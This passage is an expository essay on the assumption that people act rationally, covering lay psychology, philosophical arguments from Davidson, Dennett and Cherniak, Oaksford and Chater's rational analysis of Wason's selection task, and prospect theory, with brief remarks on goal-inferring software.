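# Naive rationality: assuming that people act rationally, in cognitive science and in AI systems that infer human goals

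## What it can mean to assume that people are rational

To assume that someone is rational is, roughly, to assume that their beliefs fit the available evidence and that their actions suit their beliefs and wants. Psychologists and economists rely on this assumption to explain how people think and choose. People without training in either field use it to work out why a neighbour did something, and engineers use it to write software that estimates a user's goals from their actions. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, ranks rationality among the most central and least well defined concepts in cognitive science. Some of the difficulty in defining it comes from treating these different uses as one.

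Ana works in an office with a café 100 metres from the door. One afternoon she walks past it and buys her coffee at another café, 400 metres away.

A psychologist might propose that Ana weighed the coffee against the walk and picked roughly the best option for her. This is the *descriptive assumption*, the claim that people's own thinking and choices come close to a rational standard. Because it is a claim about Ana herself, it is wrong about this walk if she was on the phone and didn't notice the first door.

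A colleague sees Ana from the window, walking to the farther café, and concludes that she must like it better, since otherwise she would have saved herself the walk. He has never studied how Ana makes decisions, but he expects her to have a reason. *Attributed rationality* is the claim that ordinary people expect others to act rationally, whether or not they actually do. To test this claim, researchers have to study the colleague, and Ana's actual reasons hardly matter.

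Ana also has an app that recommends cafés. It records her route and raises its estimate of how much she likes the farther one, because an engineer gave it the rule that users walk farther only for places they like more. That rule is a *design assumption*, the link between goals and behaviour that engineers build into a system that infers goals. The engineer could instead have written a rule that one visit in five is an accident and carries no information about taste.

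These claims are independent. If Ana did miss the first door, the descriptive assumption is false for her walk, but her colleague still expects her to have had a reason, and the app's estimate is wrong. In a city where everyone chose rationally but believed that their neighbours did not, the descriptive assumption would be true and attributed rationality would be false. The engineer can write any rule into the app, whatever Ana and her colleague are like.

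Agreement among observers does not change this, because everyone can hold the same lay theory and be wrong. For example, the entry on intuitive theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how people without training in mechanics seem to think that a moving object contains a force that gradually runs down. Objects do not move that way. In Newton's account, external forces change an object's motion.

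Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. They propose that people, from early childhood, assume that others choose whatever brings the most reward after subtracting the cost. The proposal describes the untaught theory people have about one another's actions and is, they write, "not a scientific account of how people act". They add that such a theory may differ from how people actually behave, and that the mathematics of utility, which early economists proposed, fails to predict behaviour in many economic settings.

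The distinction also affects what a result can support. Csibra (2017), in *Cognitive science*, reports that a model that assumes rationality predicts with high accuracy what people infer about the mental states behind others' actions. This is good evidence for attributed rationality, but because the model predicted observers' judgments, it is no evidence that the people they watched, or people in general, act rationally.

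Independent claims can still be evidence for each other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think that commonsense psychology is right at its core, since people read one another correctly more often than not. They also suggest that the first economists may have been formalizing common sense when they wrote down utility theory. People's success at reading one another is some evidence that they are rational in simple everyday choices, such as which of two snacks to reach for, but weaker evidence that they are rational in choosing a pension. People may also predict each other well for reasons unrelated to rationality. For example, a colleague who knows that Ana always goes to the farther café can predict where she will walk from her habit alone.

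### The meaning of "naive"

In this literature "naive" means untutored, not gullible. In 1958 the psychologist Fritz Heider used "naive psychology" for the general theory of mind that people apply without learning it from psychologists. "Naive physics" is the corresponding term for untaught ideas about objects and motion. Experts have naive theories too. According to the same entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, even professional astronomers take longer to verify statements on which earth-centred intuition and science disagree.

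"Naive rationality", by contrast, has no standard definition. Some related phrases have fairly definite meanings, such as the naive utility calculus and the naive theory of reasoning. *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (2024) uses the latter phrase in examining what ordinary people believe about how others form beliefs, desires and intentions. By analogy, "naive rationality" most naturally means the untutored expectation that people act rationally, which Ana's colleague holds. Engineers can copy that expectation into software without checking it, so a question about lay psychology also becomes one about AI systems.

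### Standards of rationality

Each of the three assumptions is vague until someone specifies which standard of rationality it refers to. *Human Rationality in Research* (Hahn, 2026) describes the main standards as yardsticks and treats how well people meet them as a separate, empirical question.

Logic is the oldest standard of rationality. It covers conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If Ana believes that the farther café is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, it follows from her beliefs that the café is closed today. If she also expects to buy coffee there today, her beliefs contradict each other.

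Most beliefs are matters of degree, and for these the yardstick is probability theory. Its rule for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose the farther café opens on 90 afternoons out of 100. The staff put chairs outside on 80% of open afternoons, and chairs are left out on 10% of closed ones. Ana sees no chairs. This happens on 18 of the 90 open afternoons and 9 of the 10 closed ones, so the probability that the café is open falls from 90% to 18 / (18 + 9), or about 67%. Ana should be less confident, but she should still expect to get her coffee. A person who thinks "no chairs, so it's closed"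 has ignored how rarely the café closes. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, and Hahn lists it among the most extensively studied violations of rational norms.

Decisions need a further ingredient, namely how good or bad the outcomes are. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. *Expected utility* has the same form, but a number for how much each outcome is worth to the person, its utility, takes the place of the payoff:

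expected value = Σ pᵢ xᵢ  expected utility = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

The difference between expected value and expected utility matters even for a coin toss. Ana has €100 to last until payday, and a friend offers her a bet in which she gains €50 on heads and loses €50 on tails. If she accepts, she ends up with €150 or €50, an average of €100, which is what she has if she declines. The bet is fair, so she has no reason to prefer either choice based on expected value. Now suppose that each extra euro matters to her a little less than the one before, so that her utility is the square root of the money she ends up with. Declining gives her a utility of √100 = 10, while accepting gives an expected utility of ½√150 + ½√50, about 9.66, so declining is better.

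Declining the fair bet has the same expected value as accepting it, but the two standards conflict outright if the friend raises the prize to €60. Accepting then leaves Ana with €105 on average, so declining no longer maximizes expected value. Her expected utility from accepting is still only about 9.86, so declining does maximize expected utility. A colleague who watches her refuse will think her foolish if he judges by expected value, but will learn something about her attitude to risk if he judges by expected utility.

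Expected utility theory is also very permissive, because it leaves the utilities up to the person. It mostly requires that choices be consistent with each other and puts few limits on what anyone should want. Almost any single choice is therefore rational under some assignment of utilities, but a pattern of choices may not be. Suppose Ana prefers the near café to the far one, the far one to the station kiosk, and the kiosk to the near café, while nothing else about her situation changes. No assignment of utilities can make each option in this cycle worth more than the next, so she isn't maximizing any utility.

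These standards overlap. Hahn points out that errors in logic also violate probability theory, and that decision theory includes probability. The standards also leave a lot out. Chater and Oaksford's *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* distinguishes formal principles like these from everyday rationality, meaning successful thought and action in daily life. It relates the two through rational analysis, which explains a mental ability in terms of the best solution to the problem it solves. A standard can also allow for human limits. The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, wanted to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have.

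The descriptive assumption looks doubtful by the stricter standards. *Rethinking Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, cites studies in which people systematically violate familiar principles of reasoning on a wide array of problems, and fatigue, drugs or strong emotions don't explain the errors. Researchers have long disputed whether these results show that people are irrational or that the studies used the wrong standard. However, one philosophical argument, if correct, would limit how irrational any experiment could show people to be.

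### Whether having beliefs requires being rational

According to this argument, a creature with no rationality could not have beliefs or desires, so anyone who attributes them to Ana already assumes that she is somewhat rational. If this is right, the descriptive assumption is partly true by necessity. An experimenter who seemed to find that subjects were completely irrational would actually have found that they had no beliefs.

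The philosopher Donald Davidson reached this position by considering how we interpret language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The interpreter cannot tell what the speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or the reverse. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, which is to interpret the speaker as holding true and consistent beliefs wherever that is plausible. For example, if the speaker makes a certain sound whenever a rabbit appears, the interpreter provisionally takes the sound to be about rabbits, which assumes that the speaker tends to believe there is a rabbit when there is one. The interpreter then tests the guess against further speech and revises it.

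Charity in this sense consists of two assumptions. The first, coherence, is that the speaker's beliefs fit together rationally. The second, correspondence, is that the speaker's basic beliefs are about the things that cause them. The interpreter may drop any particular attribution when the evidence counts against it, but Davidson held that the interpreter cannot drop charity itself, because without it there would be no interpretation to revise.

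Daniel Dennett instead based his argument on prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer too complex for anyone to predict from its program or circuits. The player's best hope of predicting its moves is to work out which move would be most rational, given the rules and goals of chess. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) lays it out as a procedure. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. The predictor then expects it to act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. For example, if a mouse sees a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will head for the cheese.

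Without assuming rationality, an observer cannot use the mouse's beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. The observer might grant that the mouse believes there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right, and that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. But if the observer does not also assume that the mouse draws any conclusion from this, the mouse might do anything, including walk up to the cat. Dennett concludes that it is useless to attribute beliefs to something without also assuming that it believes what follows from them. Chater links rationality to beliefs and desires more loosely, saying that to attribute a belief or desire is to expect its owner to act rationally given that belief or desire and the rest of the owner's mental states.

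Dennett's version is too demanding, because infinitely many things follow from any belief and nobody believes them all. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) sorts the possible requirements by strength. Under an ideal requirement, agents undertake every action that looks appropriate given what they believe and want. No being with limited time and memory can satisfy it, so by this standard no human has beliefs. Under a null requirement, people need only assent to what they believe, which yields almost no predictions about what they will do. Yet people do predict one another from beliefs and desires. In Cherniak's example, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire" so that his opponent will run to rescue a hidden photograph and reveal where it is. The trick works even though the opponent, like everyone, is sometimes forgetful and careless. This leaves a minimal requirement,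 under which agents attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that look appropriate to them.

Cherniak adds that people must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. Otherwise, a creature that moved at random would eventually do enough appropriate things to count as having any beliefs at all.

This argument by elimination does not show how much rationality is required. "Some" could mean noticing ninety-nine consequences in a hundred, or only one. The argument does show that the requirement is well short of the ideal, and this fits how we ordinarily describe people. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change. We conclude that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to steal two cents. Similarly, a man with a dreadful allergy to chocolate can know what will happen if he eats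 a chocolate bar and want it anyway. These descriptions make sense, even though they attribute beliefs and desires to people while calling them less than rational.

Stich grants that some failures put the attribution in doubt. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He has memorized the instruction, sees the light and is paying attention, but he doesn't order the evacuation, and he says it never occurred to him. People then start looking for a hidden motive. Stich's explanation is that observers imagine themselves in the other person's position. They have made slips in arithmetic themselves, but they cannot imagine making Otto's mistake. So people's tolerance of an error depends partly on how familiar it is, as well as on how far it departs from logic.

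Both Davidson and Dennett leave room for irrationality. Davidson suggests that a mind may have weakly separated parts, so that a person can hold conflicting attitudes without considering them together. Dennett says that an observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. But if the observer can do this and still talk sensibly about what someone believes, then having beliefs doesn't require perfect rationality, which was only a starting guess.

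Dennett also supports the starting guess by arguing that natural selection will have given creatures mostly appropriate responses. Stich replies that selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and that these may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may still do very well.

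The argument from interpretation therefore supports a modest conclusion about Ana's walk. To see her as going to the farther café for a coffee, her colleague must assume that she believes the café is there, that she wants something it offers, and that this belief and want help explain where she is walking. He need not assume that she compared the two cafés, that the farther one is better for her, or that the difference was worth another 300 metres. Those further claims require her choice to be close to optimal, and only evidence about how people choose can show whether it was.

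## Rational analysis: treating thought as fitted to its task

Nobody can tell whether Ana chose well without knowing what she was trying to do and what the streets around her office are like. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned this point into the research method called rational analysis. Oaksford and Chater (2009), in *Précis of Bayesian Rationality*, divide the method into six steps:

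1. Specify the goal of the mental ability.
2. Build a formal model of the environment in which it normally works.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would best achieve the goal, given steps 1 to 3.
5. Compare this with what people actually do.
6. Revise the analysis and repeat.

Suppose Ana has lost her keys and wants to find them quickly. On 60% of mornings they are in her coat, on 30% they are on the kitchen table, and on 10% they are somewhere else. Searching all her coat pockets takes three minutes, checking the table takes half a minute, and she can only search one place at a time. Her best plan is to start with the table. This adds half a minute to her search on the 60% of mornings when the keys are in her coat, but saves three minutes on the 30% when they are on the table, for an average saving of 0.6 minutes. Someone who knew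 only that the keys are usually in her coat would think she was searching in the wrong order.

If Ana starts with the coat, contrary to the prediction, the researcher follows step 6 and looks for something the analysis left out. Perhaps she has to put the coat on anyway, so searching it takes no extra effort. This could be a real discovery about Ana or just an excuse for a failed prediction, and much of the dispute over rational analysis is about how to tell which.

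A rational analysis leaves open how the mind reaches its solution. Ana may have fallen into a good habit without calculating anything. Oaksford and Chater compare this to a bird's wing. Aerodynamics explains the wing's shape, even though the bird knows no aerodynamics. Rational analysis also doesn't imply that people are good at written probability problems. According to Chater (1999), there must be a reason to consider the method that a rational analysis describes a good one, and the analysis must fit the data at least roughly.

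### Everyday success and formal standards

Chater and Oaksford point out that everyday rationality and formal principles seem to conflict, because people who cope well with daily life do badly on short problems in logic and probability.

One response is to trust people's intuitions and blame the formal theory. The economist Maurice Allais did this in 1953 with choices between lotteries. Each lottery has 100 tickets, and the player draws one:

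| Lottery | Tickets worth $5 million | Tickets worth $1 million | Tickets worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 91 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 98 | 1 |

According to Chater and Oaksford, most people prefer B to A and C to D. No assignment of utilities allows both preferences. Changing 90 of the worthless tickets in A to $1 million tickets turns A into C, and the same change turns B into D. This adds the same expected utility in both cases, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. Allais concluded that expected utility theory was at fault.

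The philosopher Jonathan Cohen made a similar case about logic. Suppose that if John's car is a Mini he is poor, and if it is a Rolls he is rich. In standard logic it follows that either John is rich if his car is a Mini, or he is poor if it is a Rolls. Almost everyone accepts the first statement and finds the second absurd. The second follows because standard logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false.

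Intuition is a flawed final test of good reasoning because people can share a bad intuition. Many gamblers think black is due after a run of reds, and by this standard, a community that agreed with them would be reasoning well.

The opposite response is to put the formal theory first, which requires an argument for its authority. The best-known argument for probability theory is that people whose beliefs break its rules will regard as fair a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose Ana thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. She should then regard €6 as a fair price for each of two tickets, one that pays €10 if it rains and one that pays €10 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays €12 and gets €10 back whatever the weather. Chater and Oaksford point out that the argument applies even to people who never bet, because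 Ana would still believe that each bet was fair even though together they guarantee a loss.

This argument concerns beliefs held at one time. The philosophers Danks and Eberhardt, in a commentary published with the précis, criticize attempts to extend it to how beliefs should change over time. They argue that the standard versions have absurd consequences, such as that people should never look back critically on their past beliefs. Weaker versions avoid these consequences, but they leave Bayes' rule as only one of infinitely many acceptable ways to change one's mind. Oaksford and Chater reply that they use probability as physicists and economists do, because it works, and need no deeper justification. This is a reasonable defence of probability as a scientific tool, but weaker support for the claim that people reason as they should when they follow Bayes' rule.

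Rational analysis uses the formal theory differently, to explain why people's everyday behaviour succeeds. Which theory fits a given kind of thinking is then an empirical question, and Oaksford and Chater think that for reasoning it is usually probability theory. Someone who puts 50p in a drinks machine expects a can, but the machine may be empty or the coin may stick. If one such exception made "if you put in 50p, you get a can" false, hardly any everyday "if" sentence would be true. They therefore read "if p then q" as the claim that q is probable given p. Cohen's example is then no longer puzzling, because someone is unlikely to be rich given that they have a Mini, or poor given that they have a Rolls.

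### Wason's selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced his selection task in 1966. The participant sees four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other.

The logical answer is the A and the 7. The rule is false if some card has an A on one side and a number other than 2 on the other, and only these two cards could turn out that way. The K is irrelevant. So is the 2, because the rule allows other letters to have a 2 on the back.

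Few people give this answer. In results that Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, only 4% of participants chose the A and the 7, while 46% chose the A and the 2, 33% chose only the A, and 7% chose the A, the 2 and the 7. At least 53% chose the 2, although nothing on its other side could break the rule. A common explanation was confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that agrees with a hypothesis.

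In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that psychologists were judging participants by an outdated philosophy of science, in which testing a hypothesis means trying to falsify it. In their analysis, participants treat the rule as a general claim about the world and choose the cards they expect to be most informative about it.

The calculation is easier to follow with a less abstract rule. After a party with 100 guests, Ana suspects that everyone who ate the oysters fell ill. Here p is eating the oysters and q is falling ill. Ana can question a guest she knows ate the oysters (p, like the A card), one who didn't (not-p, like the K), one who is ill (q, like the 2) or one who is well (not-q, like the 7). She asks the first two whether they fell ill and the other two whether they ate the oysters.

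She compares two hypotheses. Under dependence, everyone who ate the oysters fell ill. Under independence, the oysters made no difference. At first she gives each a probability of ½. If P is her probability for dependence, information theory measures her uncertainty in bits as

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

This is 1 bit when P is ½, as for a fair coin toss, and 0 when she is certain. Ana doesn't know in advance what a guest will answer, so she averages over the possible answers:

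expected information gain = 1 − Σ P(answer) × H(P after that answer)

Suppose 10 of the 100 guests ate the oysters, so P(p) = 0.1, and 20% of the others fell ill, so P(q | not-p) = 0.2. If falling ill was independent of eating the oysters, 20% of the oyster eaters fell ill too.

If Ana questions an oyster eater, the answer "ill" has probability 1 under dependence and 0.2 under independence, which averages to 0.6. After this answer, Bayes' rule gives dependence a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83%, and 0.65 bits of uncertainty remain. The answer "well" has probability 0.4 and rules out dependence, leaving no uncertainty. The expected gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.61 bits.

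Next she considers an ill guest. Under dependence, the 10 guests who ate the oysters and 18 of the other 90 are ill, for a total of 28. An ill guest has a 10 in 28 chance, about 36%, of having eaten the oysters, compared with 10% under independence. If this guest did eat them, the probability of dependence rises to 78%. If not, it falls to 42%. The expected information gain is about 0.07 bits.

Ana could refute dependence by finding that a guest who is well ate the oysters. This is impossible under dependence and has a 10% probability under independence, so she expects it 5% of the time. If the guest did not eat them, her confidence in dependence rises only from 50% to 53%. The expected gain is about 0.05 bits. A guest who avoided the oysters has a 20% chance of being ill under either hypothesis, so learning whether that guest is ill would not help her decide between them.

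These results depend on how common p and q are. In the middle column below, P(p) and P(q | not-p) are both 0.5. The right-hand column uses the example values from Oaksford and Chater's later précis, where q follows p only 90% of the time, and P(p) = 0.2 and P(q) = 0.3 under both hypotheses.

| Card | Gain when p and q are rare (bits) | Gain when p and q are common (bits) | Gain when the rule has exceptions (bits) |
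|---|---|---|---|
| p (A) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| q (2) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| not-q (7) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| not-p (K) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

When p and q are rare, the two most informative cards are the A and the 2, the pair that participants choose most often. When p and q are common, the 7 becomes as informative as the A, and the 2 is almost useless. The analysis therefore explains the supposed error by assuming that the properties people form hypotheses about are usually rare in their environment. Most birds are not swans, for example, and most are not white. Oaksford and Chater cite separate studies by McKenzie and colleagues to support this assumption.

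In the version without exceptions, the value for the 2 is only slightly higher than the value for the 7. If 20 guests had eaten the oysters instead of 10, the 7 would have the higher value, at 0.11 bits against 0.10, so the result depends on "rare" meaning quite rare. Allowing exceptions while holding the overall frequency of q constant makes the result less fragile. With the 90% figure, the values that best fit people's choices are 0.22 for P(p) and 0.27 for P(q), close to those in the right-hand column.

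The analysis also assumes that participants take the cards to be a sample from a larger set. If the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, even Oaksford and Chater agree that the right choice is the A and the 7. They defend the assumption by arguing that people hardly ever use "if" to describe just four objects. The psychologist Jonathan Evans objects that this relies on participants misreading their instructions. If he is right, the participants gave a sensible answer to a different question from the one they were asked.

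### Experiments that changed how common p and q were

The model predicts that people will turn over more not-q cards and fewer q cards when q is common. Oaksford and colleagues found this pattern in a 1997 experiment that let participants choose up to 15 q cards and 15 not-q cards. Several other groups found similar effects of probability.

Oberauer and colleagues did not find these effects in experiments published in 1999 and 2004. Oaksford and Chater blame weak manipulations of probability and other procedural problems. To support this explanation, Oaksford and Wakefield took the 1999 materials and had participants sample the cards during the task, so that they saw how often each kind came up. This time the effects appeared, which suggests that people respond more to frequencies they have experienced than to frequencies they have read about. This also limits the model, because people get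 their information in words in many experiments and in much of everyday life.

A rival explanation is matching bias, the tendency to choose whichever cards the rule mentions. Given the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", most people choose the A and the 2. This is the logical answer, but adding "not" to the rule probably didn't make people reason more logically. Oaksford and Chater explain the same choices by rarity. Most numbers are not 2, so the consequent "not a 2" is common, and when the consequent is common, the card that could falsify the rule (here, the 2) is worth turning over.

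Both explanations therefore predict the same choices here. In 2001, Yama designed an experiment to test them against each other. He told participants that the blood type Rh-negative was rare and used a rule of the form "if p, then not Rh-positive". Matching bias predicts that people will choose the Rh-positive card, because the rule names it, while information gain predicts that they will choose the rare Rh-negative card. The results mostly agreed with information gain. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to Wason's original results, because the two explanations predicted different choices in Yama's experiment.

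Information gain is not the only reasonable measure of how useful a card is. In a related task, Nelson found that people's judgments correlated 0.78 with information gain but negatively with a measure called diagnosticity. Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's severity of test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, recommends a measure that Karl Popper proposed, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the overall probability of the evidence. She adds that people may choose between tests according to what they stand to lose, taking a risky test if they have to be very sure of a hypothesis and a safe one if they want to avoid seeing it fail.

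*Optimal data selection*, a later review by Oaksford and Chater, compares a revised version of their model with its competitors and concludes that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task. Because they are defending their own model, their conclusion is less persuasive than Yama's experiment.

The model also does not easily explain individual behaviour. The psychologist Wagenmakers asks why most people turn over only one or two cards if every card carries some information. Oaksford and Chater answer that the wording of the task suggests choosing some cards and leaving others. That seems plausible, but it means that the calculation only ranks the cards, and something else determines how many each person turns over. Evans adds that people who find the logical answer tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Oaksford and Chater compare logic to chess, a skill that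 people can learn without it being a basic part of the mind.

### Whether any result could refute the analysis

Danks and Eberhardt argue that agreement between a Bayesian model and people's behaviour means little by itself, because almost any behaviour is Bayesian under some prior. In the earlier example, Ana thought the café was open on 90% of afternoons, saw no chairs outside, and should have lowered her confidence to about 67%. If she lowers it to 30% instead, she seems to have made a mistake, but an analyst who doesn't know her prior can say that she started at 66%, which makes 30% the correct answer. The analyst can also explain apparent mistakes by assuming different goals. For example, if Ana searches for her keys slowly, the analyst can say that she wanted to put off going to work.

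The early history of the model illustrates the worry. Evans and David Over objected in 1996 that it could not explain two sets of existing results. In their reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater modified the model so that it could. They also answered Donald Laming, who had argued that a correct Bayesian analysis of the task agrees with logic. If two Bayesian analyses of the same four cards can disagree about the right answer, much of the explanation must come from their assumptions about the task rather than from Bayes' rule.

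Revising a model to fit the data can be legitimate. It is the sixth step of rational analysis, and a good revision makes new predictions. For example, Oaksford and Chater's model of "if" sentences originally underestimated how much more readily people draw one inference than another. Given the rule "if you turn the key, the car starts", people readily infer from the key being turned that the car starts, but they are much less willing to infer from the car not starting that nobody turned the key. The revised model includes the fact that people rarely mention that a car didn't start unless someone has tried to start it, so hearing this lowers the listener's confidence in the rule. The revision also predicts that people who see a parked car should be more willing to infer that nobody turned the key than people who are told that the car didn't start, and an experiment can test this.

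The number of adjustable quantities matters too. Oberauer complains that fitting four results with two adjustable quantities is no great achievement. Oaksford and Chater point to another data set, in which their model fits 32 results with nine. This is better, though fitting known results is still weaker evidence than predicting new ones. Danks and Eberhardt themselves find it more promising to vary one feature of a task and see whether people's choices change as the model predicts. If the experimenter sets how common q is, for example, the analyst cannot choose that number to suit the result.

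A specific analysis with fixed assumptions can therefore fail, and Oberauer's experiments count against this one to the extent that participants understood the probabilities. But no single result can refute the general idea that thought is well fitted to its tasks. When a prediction fails, Oaksford and Chater revise their assumptions about the task, not the laws of probability. They compare the approach with explanations by natural selection in biology and say people should judge it by its overall results. Those results should include the analyses that failed and were later abandoned, not only the ones that worked.

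Another objection is that Bayes' rule sometimes doesn't explain the important part of an inference. The logicians Stenning and van Lambalgen discuss an experiment in which participants read that if a student has an essay to write, she studies late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Nearly everyone concludes that she does study late there. When participants also read that she studies late in the library if it is open, about half withdraw the conclusion. They seem to have realized that the library might be closed. Bayes' rule doesn't explain this, because it cannot raise a probability from zero and doesn't describe how people notice a possibility they hadn't considered. Oaksford and Chater agree that the stated premises are not enough and say that people bring in general knowledge, but in this case that knowledge is most of what needs explaining.

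### Whether a description of thought needs a standard

Evans also thinks that Oaksford and Chater overstate how well people do outside the laboratory. He points to overconfidence, hindsight bias and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take), which all affect people in everyday life, including experts. Learning and evolution don't reliably produce the best behaviour either. For example, animals often divide their visits between feeding places in proportion to how often each one has food. If one place has food 70% of the time and the other has it the remaining 30%, an animal that matches these proportions finds food on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of its visits. An animal that always went to the better place would find food on 70%.

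In reply, Oaksford and Chater accept that some behaviour results from limited memory or faulty shortcuts, and that "optimal" is often too strong a word. It may be enough that better methods are more common than worse ones. This makes the approach more believable but less precise, because saying that people do fairly well rules out much less than saying that they do one particular thing. Resource rationality is an attempt to recover some of that precision by treating the time and effort that thinking takes as part of the problem.

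Evans would prefer psychologists to find out what people actually do and to stop looking for a standard that makes it correct. The psychologist Walter Schroyens adds that Oaksford and Chater infer how people ought to reason from how they do reason, as if being common made a practice right. Oaksford and Chater answer that their "ought" is conditional on a person's goals, and that whether anyone should have those goals is a separate question. For example, someone who wants to land a rocket on the moon ought to use physics, and someone who wants to avoid contradictions ought to use logic.

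This answers Schroyens, because whether a method achieves a given goal is a question of fact, but it only partly answers Evans. Knowing that choosing the 2 is informative may explain why the habit survives. But expected information gain describes which cards in the selection task are worth turning over, and doesn't describe how participants choose them. Oaksford and Chater have proposed a set of mental shortcuts for another kind of reasoning, which involves words like "all", "some" and "most".

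### What a good fit shows about a person's goals

The conditional "ought" also limits what the method can show about what people want. A rational analysis derives the best behaviour from a goal, an environment and a set of limits, and the analyst supplies the goal in step 1. If people behave as predicted, the goal is a candidate explanation, but another goal combined with another environment might have led to the same behaviour. Participants who choose the A and the 2 may want to learn about a general rule, or they may be matching the words in it.

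The goal may also have played no part in producing the behaviour. Danks and Eberhardt argue that behaviour can be optimal for a task by coincidence, and that saying people do something because it is optimal requires showing that its optimality helped cause it. Oaksford and Chater reject this requirement because they think a rational explanation states a purpose, not a cause. Their view may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know why a behaviour works well, but it is less acceptable to someone who wants to know what Ana wants. If she checks the kitchen table first only because it is nearest to her bedroom, her search is efficient, but it is not evidence that she is in a hurry.

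Researchers can get better evidence by changing the goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In another version of the selection task, the rule is that anyone entering the country must have had a cholera inoculation, and participants have to look for people breaking it. Most now choose the person who is entering (p) and the person without an inoculation (not-q). Oaksford and Chater explain this by expected utility. For the person without an inoculation, it is

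EU(not-q) = P(p | not-q) × U(p, not-q) + P(not-p | not-q) × U(not-p, not-q)

U(p, not-q), the value of catching someone who enters without an inoculation, is positive. U(not-p, not-q) is negative because checking someone who isn't entering wastes effort. Only the p and not-q cards can expose an offender, so only they can be worth checking. The contrast with Wason's version is good evidence that people's choices depend on the goal. However, the instructions gave participants that goal, so the experiment shows how they pursued it but doesn't show that an observer could have inferred it from their choices.

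The psychologist Wim De Neys describes a study in which Houdé and colleagues trained participants to suppress their first response, without teaching them the logical answer. More participants then chose the p and not-q cards. De Neys concludes that they had been trying to follow logic all along but had failed to resist an appealing wrong answer. If he is right, many participants in the ordinary task don't have the goal that Oaksford and Chater's analysis assigns them, however well the analysis fits their choices. Oaksford and Chater reply that a conflict between two responses doesn't require a separate system for logic, because a logically valid argument can still give weak support to its conclusion when its premises are doubtful. This explains how a conflict could arise, but it doesn't show what the participants were trying to do.

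A well-supported goal may still be narrower than what people ordinarily mean by "goal". "Reduce uncertainty about the rule" is a goal for one mental ability during one task, and a participant who pursues it may mainly want to finish and go home. Chater himself has come to doubt that people have stable preferences stored in their minds. But if Ana does have a reason for checking the table first, an experimenter could test whether it is speed by telling her that her train is an hour late. If she still starts with the table, speed probably wasn't the reason.

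## Rationality under limited time, memory and effort

Ana's search for her keys is hard to score, because nobody else knows how much she values a minute of her morning. Gambles are easier because the experimenter sets every payoff and probability, so anyone can calculate which option has the higher expected value and compare it with what people choose.

People depart from expected value in a regular way, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, summarize it as a fourfold pattern. People take risks for unlikely gains and to escape likely losses, but they play safe with likely gains and unlikely losses. For example:

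| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Of winning €100 | Prefers the gamble to a sure €5 | Prefers a sure €95 to the gamble |
| Of losing €100 | Pays €5 to avoid the gamble | Prefers the gamble to a sure loss of €95 |

In each case the gamble and the sure amount have the same expected value. The square-root utility that made Ana decline a fair coin toss would make her decline all four gambles, so it cannot explain why people accept two of them.

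Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, *prospect theory*, values a gamble as

V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

where v(x) is how good or bad a gain or loss of x feels and π(p) is the weight a person gives to a probability p. Suppose Ana gives a 5% chance a weight of 12.5% and a 95% chance a weight of 87.5%, and that v(x) is simply x. The unlikely prize then feels worth €12.50, so she prefers it to €5, while the likely prize feels worth €87.50, so she prefers a sure €95. With losses the signs change and her choices reverse. Prospect theory also allows a loss to matter more than an equal gain, which would explain why most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100.

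### A test on thousands of gambles

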